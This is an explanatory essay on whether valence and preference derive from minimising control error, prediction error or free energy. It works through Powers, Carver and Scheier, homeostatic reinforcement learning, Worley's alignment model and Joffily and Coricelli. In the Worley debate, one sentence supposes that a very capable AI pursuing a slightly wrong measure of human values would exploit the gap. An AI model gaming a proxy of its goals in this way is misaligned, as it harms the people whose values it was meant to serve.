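# Can preferences and valence arise from minimising uncertainty?

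## Valence, preference and the quantities that agents are said to minimise

Valence is whether a state is positive, negative or neutral for the agent in it. Pain has negative valence, water has positive valence for a thirsty animal, and a glance at a blank wall is usually neutral. Researchers in control theory, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind have proposed that valence and preference arise from a simpler process inside the agent that reduces an error or an uncertainty. In the simplest version, a low-level process tracks how well it is doing this. Success registers as good, failure as bad and an undecided case as neutral, and the agent's more complex likes and dislikes develop from these evaluations. Sander Van de Cruys, for instance, treats emotions as continuous feedback on whether uncertainty, relative to one's predictions, is rising or falling.

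The idea dates back at least to 1873, when Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, suggested that mental processes are pleasant as they approach complete stability beyond a certain limit and unpleasant as they move away from it beyond another, with a zone of indifference in between. Freud (1922), in *Beyond the pleasure principle*, related displeasure to a rise in the quantity of excitation in the mind and pleasure to a fall, and added that the feeling probably depends on how much the excitation changes in a given time. He thought that his view and Fechner's were essentially the same. Mattos (2025), in *Fechner’s tendency to stability in Freud’s work*, doubts that the two fit together rigorously, given what each author meant by stability and pleasure. The idea also draws on physiology. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for the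 body's way of keeping variables such as temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby generalised this in *Design for a Brain* (1952), arguing that an organism has "essential variables" that must stay within limits if it is to survive, and that its behaviour is adaptive when it keeps them there. Homeostasis and essential variables are ideas about survival, which later theorists connected to pleasure.

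### Does a thermostat prefer anything?

Preference, unlike valence, is comparative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one item at a time. For simple machines and animals, it is more useful to define a preference as just a disposition to bring about one outcome rather than another. Under either definition, a person can prefer a state with negative valence, as when a patient chooses a root canal over months of toothache. Someone enjoying the sun on her face is in a state with positive valence but need not be ranking it against anything.

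A proto-preference is a positive or negative evaluation in a low-level process, from which full preferences might be built. An example is an animal's recoil from a smell before it has represented any alternative to that smell. Preferences rank options, but two negative evaluations can be ranked only if they share a scale. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues that valence provides a common scale on which people and animals trade off quite different goods and harms.

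The usual test case is the thermostat. It has a set point, the value at which a control system is designed to hold a signal, and when connected to a boiler it reliably produces 20 degrees rather than 15. So it has a preference in the thin sense. Most people feel that this is a mistake, and philosophers have given different accounts of why.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really does have beliefs and desires. He includes the thermostat, but as a degenerate case, because nothing inside it is specific to warmth. The same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can detect shivering occupants, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around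 for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until for practical purposes its states can only be about heat. On this view, the degree to which a system desires warmth in particular depends on how richly it connects to its surroundings.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter requirement, which he calls the unity condition. We may attribute wants to something only if doing so unifies behaviours that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical fails this test, because all instances of the behaviour already share that trigger. An animal passes if it gets food by many different movements, in situations that have only the availability of food in common. The thermostat fails for the same reason as the sea creature, because, as Bennett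 points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, all of its behaviour is explained by a single causal chain that can be described without mentioning goals.

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) reserves the word "preference" for internal states that represent the expected value of outcomes or actions. Behaviour that happens to maximise something is not enough. Such states are useful when an animal must choose among actions with different drawbacks and benefits, as when a watering hole and a predator are both in view, whereas a thermostat with one switch has no such choice to make. Spurrett thinks that many animals have preferences, including some insects, and that these states need not be conscious or available for reasoning.

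Most of this dispute therefore depends on how much the word "preference" is taken to include. The case for valence in a thermostat is weaker. According to Carruthers, valence guides choice among imagined options, drives learning about what is worth having, and biases perception and attention. The thermostat's error signal only closes a switch. That makes it more like an action tendency, such as fear readying an animal to run, which Carruthers distinguishes from valence. A rival theory treats valence as a kind of command, "more of this" or "less of this", and an error signal that drives correction looks closer to that. But the command concerns an *experience*, and nobody has given a reason to think that a thermostat has any. Carruthers defends the view that valence represents value. On that view, to count as valence, an error signal would also have to carry information about what is good or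 bad for the organism.

### Four quantities under one name

"Minimising uncertainty" can refer to control error, prediction error, surprise or entropy, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

Control error is the difference between a set point and the sensed value. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the control error is 5 degrees. Calculating it requires no probabilities or forecasts. Prediction error is the difference between the input an agent predicts and the input it gets. A tenant who knows the boiler is broken and expects her flat to be at 15 degrees has no prediction error when she comes home and finds it at 15, but the control error is still 5 degrees. If the landlord has repaired the boiler without telling her and the flat is at 20, there is no control error, but her prediction error is 5 degrees.

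The two coincide only if one counts the set point as a prediction. Theorists of active inference, which holds that perception and action both serve to minimise a quantity called free energy, do this. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* that one can model a reflex as an action that brings about observations consistent with a set point, treating the set point as one of the agent's prior beliefs. The tenant then has two expectations at once, a forecast of 15 degrees and a standing expectation of 20. This modelling choice is legitimate but optional, and much depends on it.

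Surprise, in the technical sense, is a property of an outcome under a probabilistic model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that outcome, and it has no necessary connection with the emotion of the same name. Suppose that the tenant's model gives a warm flat a probability of 0.9 and a cold one 0.1. With natural logarithms, which make the unit the nat, the surprises are

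−ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats for warm, and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats for cold.

Entropy is the average surprise she should expect, given her beliefs:

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats.

Entropy best deserves the name "uncertainty", since it belongs to the whole distribution and is the same whichever outcome occurs. If she had thought warm and cold equally likely, her entropy would have been higher, at 0.693 nats, but finding the flat cold would have surprised her far less, at 0.693 nats instead of 2.303. So an agent can be more uncertain and less surprised at the same time. Average surprise equals entropy only if the model is right. If her flat is in fact cold on half of all days but she still assigns probabilities of 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold, her surprise will average 1.204 nats, nearly four times what she should expect given her beliefs.

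These quantities are related under simplifying assumptions. If a model's predictions follow a bell curve, the surprise of an observation is the squared prediction error divided by twice the variance, plus a term that depends only on the width of the curve. The inverse of the variance is the precision, which is the confidence given to the prediction. The same error contributes more surprise when the agent is more confident. An error of 5 degrees contributes 12.5 nats when the standard deviation is 1 degree, but only 0.5 nats when it is 5 degrees.

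Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, use the link between surprise and entropy to explain why an organism should minimise a quantity of this kind. Living things persist, which means that they spend most of their time in a small proportion of their possible states, so the distribution of their states has low entropy. For a system in a steady state, entropy is surprise averaged over time. Parr and Friston conclude that biological systems must minimise their surprise at any given time. This conclusion does not strictly follow, because a long-run average can stay low despite a few very surprising moments. The argument also assumes a model in which the states compatible with survival are the probable ones.

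### Free energy and the two ways to lower it

An agent usually cannot calculate its surprise directly. To find the probability of an observation it would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced it, and there are too many. Variational free energy is a computable substitute. It requires a generative model, meaning the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world, *s*, cause its observations, *o*. One standard way of writing it is

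F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden states, and p(s|o) is the belief it would have after the observation if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprise. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than the surprise and equals it only when q(s) matches p(s|o).

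The agent can compute F without knowing p(s|o) because, as Whyte and colleagues note, F also equals complexity minus accuracy, and the agent can compute both. Complexity is the divergence of the agent's current belief from its belief before the observation. Accuracy is the log probability that the model assigns to the observation given its causes, averaged over the agent's current beliefs about those causes. The agent therefore lowers F by explaining the observation without changing its beliefs more than the observation warrants.

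Joffily and Coricelli's *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (2013) describes two ways an agent can lower its free energy: it can adjust its internal states to predict better, or act to make its sensations match its predictions. The tenant finds the flat cold, which has a surprise of 2.303 nats, and thinks it equally likely that the boiler has failed or that a window is open. Suppose that perfect reasoning would give the open window a probability of 0.8. Her divergence from the ideal belief is then 0.223 nats, and her free energy is 2.526 nats. Thinking harder can lower her free energy to 2.303 nats but no further, because revising her belief about the cause doesn't change the surprise of the observation. If she shuts the window and the flat warms up, the surprise of her new observation is 0.105 nats.

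Learning is a slower form of changing beliefs, and it does alter the surprise. After a winter of cold evenings, the tenant may come to give cold a probability of one half, which lowers its surprise from 2.303 nats to 0.693 even though the flat is no warmer. Whether she ends up warm or merely used to the cold depends on which of her expectations can change, and the formula for F does not specify which.

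### Sign, content and feeling

We can ask three different questions about any theory that derives valence from error: whether it explains how a system sorts its states into positive, negative and neutral, whether it explains why particular states count as positive, and whether it gives us reason to think that the system feels anything. Suppose the thermostat has a lamp that glows green within one degree of the set point, glows red more than three degrees away, and stays dark in between. The device sorts its states into positive, negative and neutral, but the person who turned the dial decided which temperature counts as positive, and the lamp gives us no reason to think that the device feels the cold.

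One question is whether the process yields good, bad and neutral at all. A control error has a plus or minus sign, but the sign marks the direction of the correction, and too hot is as wrong as too cold. The size of the error cannot fall below zero, which is its best value, and the same is true of the surprise of a discrete outcome. To get "good" as well as "bad", a theorist has to add something, such as the threshold in the lamp or a rate of change. Joffily and Coricelli use the rate of change, so valence is positive while free energy is falling, and a highly surprising state is neutral if free energy holds steady. Carruthers reports that largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence, and denies that the two lie on one dimension around a midpoint. This complicates any account of this type, because a single rising and falling quantity would seem to put them on such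 a dimension.

The question of content is whether the process determines *what* the agent values. In the tenant's case, swapping the words "warm" and "cold" would leave every number unchanged. Joffily and Coricelli accept this consequence. In their framework, expected states replace desired ones, and they remark that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would not survive long. Parr and Friston likewise give prior beliefs about outcomes the role that utility functions have in economics. This leaves open where those beliefs come from. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks where objective functions come from and looks for an answer in higher-order functions defined on the agent itself, using expected prediction error as his worked example. A further difficulty, from biology, is that the signal an organism regulates may not be the thing it needs. Spurrett's example is artificial sweetener,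 which activates receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar, so an animal could keep that signal exactly at its set point and still starve.

A further question is whether the agent experiences the evaluation. Carruthers argues that valence need not be conscious, partly because the valence attached to an unconscious state can draw attention to that state and so make it conscious. If he is right, a process could have both a sign and a content without involving any experience. Whyte and colleagues do not regard active inference as a theory of consciousness in itself. The minimal theory they extract from it concerns the properties of systems that already show the phenomena of consciousness, not how consciousness emerges.

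## Control theory: evaluation as distance from a set point or speed of approach

A thermostat with a coloured lamp needs a rule for how its error turns the lamp red, green or dark. Control theorists have proposed two such rules for minds. Evaluation could depend on the size of the gap between the sensed value and the set point, or on how fast that gap is closing. Both rules require a feedback loop. William Powers, an American engineer, gave one of the most detailed accounts of such loops in living things in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973).

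### Powers's control loop

Powers held that organisms vary their actions to keep what they perceive at a particular value. In his control loop, a sensor turns a physical quantity into a perceptual signal, *p*. A comparator subtracts *p* from the set point, which Powers called the reference signal, *r*, to get the error, *e* = *r* − *p*. An output device turns the error into action, which changes the quantity the sensor measures. Other influences, which Powers called disturbances, act on the same quantity, and the loop can counteract them without sensing them.

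Suppose that a room would be at 5 degrees without heating, and that a heater adds 49 degrees of warmth for every degree of error. If *d* is the temperature without heating and *G* is the heater's strength, then

p = d + G(r − p), which gives e = (r − d) / (1 + G).

With the reference at 20 degrees, the error settles at 0.3 degrees and the heater supplies 14.7 degrees, so the room is at 19.7. If a cold front then lowers *d* to −5, the error rises to 0.5 and the heater supplies 24.5 degrees, so the room is at 19.5. The room has cooled by only 0.2 degrees, although *d* fell by 10, because the heater's output rose by almost enough to cancel the drop. An observer who watched only the heater might conclude that it was responding to the cold outside, although it has no outdoor sensor. Powers thought that psychologists made this mistake when they described behaviour as a response to stimuli.

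Two features of the example matter for valence. First, the error never reaches zero, because a heater of this kind needs some error to produce heat. If every error were bad for the system that had it, a loop in perfect working order would always be in a slightly bad state. Second, the loop controls the sensor's reading, not the room's actual temperature. A sensor that reads two degrees too high would leave the room two degrees colder than it should be, with no change in the error.

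Powers arranged a person's many loops in a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference of a lower one. Someone who wants to reach the station by nine needs to walk at a certain speed, which requires a certain length of stride, which requires certain tensions in the leg muscles. The higher loop specifies only what the lower loop should perceive, and the lower loop produces whatever movements achieve this on ice, uphill or with a heavy bag. Powers proposed nine levels, from the intensity of a sensation at the bottom to "system concepts", such as a person's idea of who she is, at the top. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control* compares this with theories in which higher layers of the brain predict the input of lower ones, and concludes that "set points" and "predictions" are two attempts at the same idea.

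The hierarchy partly explains why an agent values particular things. The walker values a long stride because it increases speed, and values speed because it helps in catching the train. Loops can also conflict. If one loop requires a person to speak up in a meeting and another requires her to avoid attention, they send incompatible references to the loops that control her voice, and at least one of the two will have a lasting error. Powers thought such conflicts were a major source of psychological distress.

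People are not born with control loops for activities such as catching trains, so Powers needed to explain how the hierarchy develops. He proposed a separate system that monitors "intrinsic" variables, mostly physiological ones, whose references are inherited. When these variables depart from their references, the intrinsic error causes random changes in the learned hierarchy, which he called reorganisation. Changes continue while the error is large and stop when it is small, so an arrangement that keeps the body in good condition tends to persist. A hungry infant, for example, can keep changing its behaviour until the hunger stops, without knowing in advance which behaviour will bring food. Ashby had built a machine that worked on a similar principle, rewiring itself at random whenever one of its essential variables left its limits.

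Intrinsic error therefore looks like a one-sided proto-preference. Large intrinsic errors change the hierarchy, while small ones don't, so the process distinguishes bad from acceptable but has no distinct state for good.

In a chapter on emotion in the 2005 edition of his book, Powers described an emotion as a combination of a goal and the sensed state of the body, rather than equating feeling with error. A large error in a higher loop changes the references for the muscles, heart, lungs and glands, which prepares the body for action. The person senses this preparation as a feeling. Two people facing an aggressive dog may have equally fast heartbeats, but the one who wants to escape is afraid, while the one who wants to hit the dog is angry. The error and the arousal fade if the action succeeds at once, but if something blocks it, the arousal persists and becomes unpleasant. On this account,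 most errors in a person's nervous system have no noticeable valence because the loops correct them too quickly.

### The speed of progress

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, two American psychologists who had adopted Powers's hierarchy, thought that a second kind of loop was needed to explain affect, the psychologists' word for feelings with a positive or negative character. Carver and Scheier (1990), in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*, argued that one loop reduces the distance to a goal while another monitors how quickly the first is reducing it. The second loop compares this speed with a criterion speed, and the difference is affect:

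affect = actual speed of progress − criterion speed.

If a walker's criterion is 5 km/h, she feels good at 6 km/h, bad at 4 km/h and neither at 5 km/h, whether she has 10 km or 100 metres left to walk. A theory based on distance would instead predict that she feels better at 4 km/h with 100 metres left than at 6 km/h with 10 km left.

Unlike the size of an error, the difference between a speed and its criterion can be positive or negative, so the theory allows for good, bad and neutral feelings. The walker at 5 km/h may still have a large error in the distance loop, but she feels neutral because she is reducing it at the expected rate. Someone can also feel bad while getting closer to what she wants, as the walker at 4 km/h does.

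Carver and Scheier treated affect as the error of a control loop, and control loops reduce errors in both directions. If the walker is at 6 km/h, the second loop has an error of +1, which she removes by slowing down. They called this coasting, and suggested that it is useful because a person who is ahead on one goal can turn to others. In this theory, positive affect is a signal that the agent can do less, rather than something she maximises. Many theories of motivation, including those based on reward, predict the opposite. Experimenters have since tested both coasting and the basic claim about speed.

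The theory can also explain why success stops feeling good. Carver and Scheier proposed that the criterion shifts with experience, usually slowly. If the walker averages 6 km/h for months, her criterion may rise to 6. Walking at that speed then feels neutral, and her old pace of 5 feels bad. They also applied the theory to things people want to get away from, where progress is an increase in distance. Doing well at this feels like relief and doing badly feels like anxiety, while doing well or badly at ordinary goals feels closer to elation or sadness.

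The speed-of-approach account fits some goals better than others. When the walker arrives, her speed drops to zero, which is 5 km/h below her criterion, so the formula, taken literally, would make arrival the worst moment of the walk. The natural fix is to say that the criterion lapses when she reaches the goal and another goal takes over. For goals of keeping something as it is, such as staying warm or staying married, there may never be any progress to measure. Such a goal would affect feelings only when something had gone wrong and the person was putting it right.

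The theory has to explain why the walker's criterion is 5 km/h, as well as why she wants to reach the station. Her deadline explains the criterion, since she has an hour to walk 5 km. Many goals have no deadline, and then the criterion has to come from past experience, other people's progress or temperament. If a researcher infers the criterion from how the person feels, the theory fits any result, because some criterion would reconcile any speed with any feeling.

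### Reward as a fall in distance

Keramati and Gutkin connected control theory with reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, while physiology describes the variables that an animal must regulate but usually not how it learns to regulate them. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed that an outcome's reward is the amount by which it brings the body closer to its set point.

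They call the distance from the set point the drive, *D*, following the American psychologist Clark Hull, who had argued in the 1940s that animals learn whatever reduces their drives. If *H* is the state of the body at a given time, then

reward = D(H before) − D(H after).

Suppose the drive *D* is the square of a food deficit. Two units of food reduce a deficit of 6 to 4, which is worth 36 − 16 = 20. The same two units reduce a deficit of 2 to zero, which is worth only 4, so the food is worth five times as much to the hungrier animal. If the drive were the deficit itself rather than its square, the food would be worth 2 in both cases. The reward can also be negative. If an animal with a deficit of 1 eats four units, it overshoots by 3, and the meal is worth 1 − 9 = −8.

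When the drive combines several bodily variables, it can represent how one need affects another. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each deviation to a power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*-th root. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, two units of food are worth 20 to an animal that has a food deficit of 6 and is not thirsty. If it also has a water deficit of 6, they are worth about 11.5. Thirst therefore reduces the value of food without a special rule linking the two. The formula gives different goods a common scale, which a set of separate thermostats would not.

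Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that seeks as much reward as possible will also keep its body as stable as possible. The proof is short. Let γ be the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step that it has to wait. The total discounted reward from an initial drive D₀ is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and rearranging the terms gives

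D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so if γ is between 0 and 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the bracket, which is the discounted sum of all future drives. The behaviour that maximises reward therefore also minimises deviation from the set point.

The condition on γ is essential because without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last drives matter. Consider an animal with a deficit of 6 that can eat until the deficit is gone, or first let it grow to 8 and then eat until it is gone. Eating immediately gives a reward of 36. Waiting gives −28 and the larger meal then gives 64, which also adds up to 36. An animal that did not discount would therefore have no reason to avoid the extra hunger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second plan is worth −28 + 0.9 × 64 = 29.6, so eating immediately is better. Keramati and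 Gutkin take this as a reason that animals discount the future, a tendency economists often treat as a weakness.

The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, so it does not guarantee that an animal will learn that behaviour or find enough food to survive. It also assumes that the reward reflects the real change in the body. Digestion is slow, so an animal must usually evaluate food before the nutrients arrive. Keramati and Gutkin therefore have the animal estimate the food's effect from taste and other sensory cues. If the estimate is wrong, as with artificial sweetener, maximising reward is no longer equivalent to keeping the body stable.

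The drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning is a distance from the set point, but the reward is a change in that distance, so the theory has something in common with Carver and Scheier's. The main difference is that it rewards any approach to the set point, while theirs requires the approach to be fast enough. The walker at 4 km/h would receive a reward at every step, whereas Carver and Scheier's theory predicts that she would be unhappy. The two proposals may not conflict, since one describes a learning signal and the other a feeling, and a person can learn that a route works while being frustrated by how long it takes. But a theorist who identifies valence with a single signal has to choose between them.

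Neither theory derives the goal from the process. Keramati and Gutkin include the set point in their definition of the drive. If they had chosen a fatal body temperature as the set point, their proof would still hold, and it would show that a reward-seeking agent reliably brings its body to that temperature and dies.

### Worley's proposal

The strongest claim that error signals are the source of everything people value comes from Gordon Worley, who writes about aligning AI with human values. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) treats values as inputs to how people make decisions. His best guess is that these inputs are valence, and that valence comes from minimising prediction error.

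Worley first stated the idea in terms of predictive coding, a theory in which each layer of the brain predicts the input from the layer below and passes on its errors. He thought of the brain as a hierarchy of control systems that work this way. On his account, a system sends a positive signal when its prediction error is low, a negative one when it is high, and a neutral one when it has too little information for either. As these signals move up the hierarchy, people experience them as good, bad or neutral. People have mixed feelings when different systems send different signals about the same thing. Worley inferred that familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, and that unpredictability is why people find some strangers creepy. He also argued for the view from introspection.

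In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley mostly accepts Carruthers's evidence that valence is a single natural kind, but objects that treating valence as a representation of value explains something simple in terms of something more complicated. He also rejects the view that valence and value are the same thing, because the brain could not then compute one from the other. On his "constructive account", values are what it is like for a brain to add up its valence signals. Carruthers can say that when an animal fills up on sweetener, its valence misrepresents what is good for it. On Worley's account, there is no independent value for the signal to misrepresent, unless another control system, such as one that monitors blood sugar, sends its own signal.

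The formal model begins with the set of all possible states of the world, as a particular person perceives them. Each control system in her brain has a valence function, *v*, which gives every perceived state a real number. An aggregation function, *a*, combines these numbers into one, and Worley calls the result her preference function:

P(x) = a(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x)).

The person prefers state *x* to state *y* if P(x) is greater than P(y), and is indifferent if they are equal. Suppose she is choosing between an evening at home and dinner with friends, and the scores are simply added. Home scores +2 for warmth, −3 for food and −1 for company, a total of −2. Dinner scores −1 for warmth, +3 for food and +1 for company, a total of 3, so she prefers dinner. Worley then defines an aligned AI by a condition relating the AI's utility function to the person's preference function.

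Worley starts from valence because he hopes that measuring it would require fewer assumptions than inferring people's values from their behaviour, as economists and AI researchers usually do. The same behaviour is compatible with many different values, so these researchers have to assume something about how rational people are. Neuroscientists could, at least in principle, measure valence.

He acknowledges that the model, by giving every state a number, ranks all possible states of the world, which no finite brain could do. He also acknowledges that it describes preferences at an instant and does not explain how they change or which of them a person would keep on reflection. He calls the whole project a bet that neuroscience will confirm the constructive account.

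Another limitation is that the model does not include prediction error. The valence functions can be any functions that return numbers, and Worley intends the model to make sense even if the brain is not made of control systems. Any consistent ranking of a finite set of states fits the model, since a single valence function could number the states in order. The model shows how signals could combine into preferences, but the claim that those signals measure error needs separate support.

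### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism of Worley's idea appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. Jessica Taylor pointed out that things can be unpredictable and good, such as creative work and children, or predictable and bad, such as solitary confinement. She asked what would falsify the theory if this did not. Worley replied that some set points change slowly or not at all, so a person in solitary confinement can predict her day perfectly and still have less company than her set point requires. He admitted that such explanations are close to just-so stories as long as nobody can check them in the brain.

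This reply led another commenter to object to the word "prediction". If a system changes its model to fit the world, the model is a prediction. If it changes the world to fit the model, the model is an intention. A "prediction" that a system cannot update, and that it pursues by acting, is therefore an intention under another name. The commenter suggested replacing "prediction" with "set point" wherever the value was fixed, and Worley was happy to do so. (Philosophers have a longer-running dispute over whether desires can be predictions.)

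Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued that evolution would probably not have produced creatures that minimise prediction error. Engineers often find that reinforcement learning systems learn better with an extra reward for reaching states they cannot yet predict. An agent penalised for prediction error would explore too little. Worley replied that a control system could itself drive exploration. It would monitor the number of errors signalled by other control systems, with the normal number as its set point. If there were too few errors, it would send negative signals, which the person would experience as restlessness.

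Demski doubted that this would work, because one system seeking errors would have to overpower all the others avoiding them. He thought human curiosity tracks something closer to the *rate* at which prediction error falls. Television static is unpredictable, but people find it boring because there is nothing to learn from it. Music can keep setting up and breaking patterns in ways a listener gradually comes to understand. This is a better account of curiosity than Worley's, and as in Carver and Scheier's view, progress matters more than the remaining error. It also explains why a piece of music can lose its appeal once the listener knows it completely, which is hard to explain if the familiar is good by definition.

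Demski suggested why prediction error can look like the basis of values even if it isn't. Whatever its values are, any competent agent that has learned its surroundings will repeat the actions that work and steer towards the same outcomes, so it will end up in predictable states. Someone who eats the same few dishes every week may do so because she likes those dishes, not because she likes familiarity. People's tendency to end up in predictable circumstances is therefore weak support for the theory.

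He also argued that the theory has to explain why people distinguish what they want from what they expect. People sometimes confuse the two, treating the normal as good and the strange as bad, but the difference matters in planning. Someone who expects the train to be on time makes plans that depend on it, while someone who only wants it to be on time thinks about what could delay it and looks up the bus. Worley suggested that people observe goals and beliefs differently, since goals tend to produce visible action and beliefs tend to stay in the mind, but said he was not satisfied with this answer. Demski replied that this does not distinguish them, because a person may never act on an impossible goal, and a sudden fright moves the body through something much more like a belief.

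Demski also objects that, in a network whose parts each learn to predict their own input, fixing one part's prediction does not make the network act to fulfil it. The neighbouring parts learn to ignore the fixed signal because it carries no information. To make the network pursue the fixed value, a designer would have to add a component that acts to reduce the error. Powers's loop has such a component by design, because its error drives an output that changes the perceived quantity. Worley replied that he did not expect the brain as a whole to have a goal of learning or reducing error, and that the parts with fixed set points could be positioned to have more influence over behaviour.

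In this exchange, Worley conceded that he was really thinking of homeostatic control systems in general, only some of which learn in a way that resembles prediction. In the comments on *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he explains that by minimising prediction error he means only that a system is getting closer to its set point and that feedback signals this. This resolves the objections about novelty and boredom, since a control system can have a set point for variety as easily as for anything else. But the proposal loses what made it distinctive, because nothing about control systems in general implies that predictable things are good. It is also unclear whether the signal measures speed of approach, as *getting closer* implies, or distance from the set point, as Worley says elsewhere.

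Other critics accepted much of the account of valence but rejected the step from valence to values. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Worley's agenda, thought it plausible that the brain computes a single currency for rating both decisions and predictions, but denied that this currency is what people mean by their values. For Steiner, preferences are patterns we find when we describe a person as an agent, while an input to her decisions belongs to a lower level of description. A commenter on *Values, Valence, and Alignment* argued that most people would refuse a drug that maximised their positive valence signals for life. Valence may have trained their wants, but they now have those wants, and refusing the drug is one of their values. Worley replied that a detailed model of the brain would still allow smaller leaps of inference than watching behaviour. This is an argument for measuring valence,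 but the measurements would show the refusal only if the thought of the drug itself had negative valence.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether alignment requires a theory of values. He wrote that he and his friends are confused about human values, yet he considers them more or less aligned with him. Worley answered that this works only because friends have limited power. A very capable AI that pursued a slightly wrong measure of human values would exploit the difference, so Worley wanted to model the process that generates values and not just its results. Shah was not convinced that this would be easier or more accurate, arguing that humans are much easier to model than the evolution that produced them. Worley agreed that modelling the generating process is harder, but expected the easier methods to fail.

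### Where the highest set points come from

If the "predictions" are treated as set points, Demski's remaining question is how minimising error differs from pursuing arbitrary goals. Any goal can serve as a set point, and the distance from it can count as the error. A theorist who wants to represent a person's values as set points must first know what that person values.

In a hierarchy like Powers's, higher loops set the references of lower ones, but the highest loops have nothing above them to set theirs. For bodily variables, natural selection is a reasonable explanation of where these references come from, since animals that regulated their temperature around a fatal value left no descendants. It also explains why an inherited set point need not be a good forecast. Demski's example is sex, of which many animals get far less than would satisfy them. The set point persists because it helped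 their ancestors reproduce, even though it has been wrong as a prediction for most of their lives.

Selection does less to explain an ideal such as honesty or a wish to finish a crossword. Powers could say that reorganisation keeps ideals that have reduced intrinsic error in the past. But a hunger striker is then hard to explain, because her principles persist even though they keep her intrinsic error high for weeks. Either the intrinsic variables include more than bodily needs, in which case the theory would have to specify what else they include, or reorganisation is too slow or too weak to overturn a settled principle.

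Gershman sharpens the general difficulty by noting how readily people invent new objectives. A child can decide not to step on the cracks in the pavement and be annoyed a minute later when she does. Given the new reference, a control loop explains her annoyance, but evolution did not supply a reference for cracks. A higher-order function of the kind he proposes could explain why a child picks a game that is neither trivial nor impossible for her. But that function is itself an objective, and something other than the control loop has to explain why she has it.

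## Free energy theory: definitions of valence and their simulations

Control theorists have to know a person's goals before they can measure her progress towards them. Active inference theorists have tried to do without a separate list of goals by tracking how the agent's free energy rises and falls. Several have defined valence in terms of these changes and simulated agents that have it. Their definitions give the same result in many everyday cases, but different results in one that seems easy, where someone expects to lose and wins.

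### Valence as falling free energy

Joffily and Coricelli define the valence of a state as the rate at which free energy falls while the agent is in it:

valence = −dF/dt.

If an agent's free energy falls from 5 nats to 3 in a second, its valence averages +2 during that second. If free energy climbs back to 5 in the next second, valence averages −2. Valence is zero when free energy stays constant, whether at 1 nat or at 10.

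Joffily and Coricelli treat valence as a by-product of perception and learning that the agent does not need to represent, although they allow that humans and some other organisms might do so. They assume an agent's model has many levels, from raw sensation to abstract matters such as social rank, and give each level its own free energy. The same event can then be good at one level and bad at another, as in Worley's account of mixed feelings.

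They also use the second derivative, which describes whether a rise or fall in free energy is speeding up or slowing down, to separate six emotions. Suppose that a woman smells smoke in her kitchen, and that her free energy at successive moments is

1, 2, 4, 5, 4, 2, 1 nats.

She is afraid as her free energy climbs from 2 to 4 nats, faster than it climbed from 1 to 2. She is unhappy as it rises more slowly from 4 to 5. She is relieved when it turns down from 5 to 4, hopeful as the fall speeds up from 4 to 2, and happy as the fall slows from 2 to 1. She would be disappointed if it then started to rise again. On this account, a free energy of 4 nats goes with fear when it is rising and relief when it is falling.

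The definitions partly determine the order in which emotions can occur. If free energy changes smoothly, its rise must slow before it can start to fall, so a frightened person must become unhappy before she is relieved. That seems wrong for someone who sees at once that the smoke is only burnt toast, unless the unhappy phase can be too short to notice. It is also unclear why the second derivative, which describes how the curve is bending now, should define hope and fear, which are about the future. Joffily and Coricelli assume that an accelerating fall in free energy amounts to hoping for a state of lower free energy soon.

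Philosophers and psychologists more often distinguish these emotions by certainty. A traveller is happy that her train is on time if she is sure it is, and hopes it is if she is unsure. Joffily and Coricelli leave certainty out of their definitions, but used a simulation to check whether hope and fear still occur with greater uncertainty.

### The slot machine

The simulation mainly tested Joffily and Coricelli's proposal that the function of valence is to control how fast an agent learns. When free energy is rising, the world has probably changed, so the agent should give more weight to recent evidence. When free energy is falling, the agent's model is working, so it should change its beliefs more slowly. In their equations, positive valence reduces the variance of the agent's belief and negative valence increases it, making the agent less certain and the next observation more influential.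 A further constant, which they call mood, shifts the variance at every step regardless of what happens, so an agent in a negative mood is always a little less certain than it would otherwise be.

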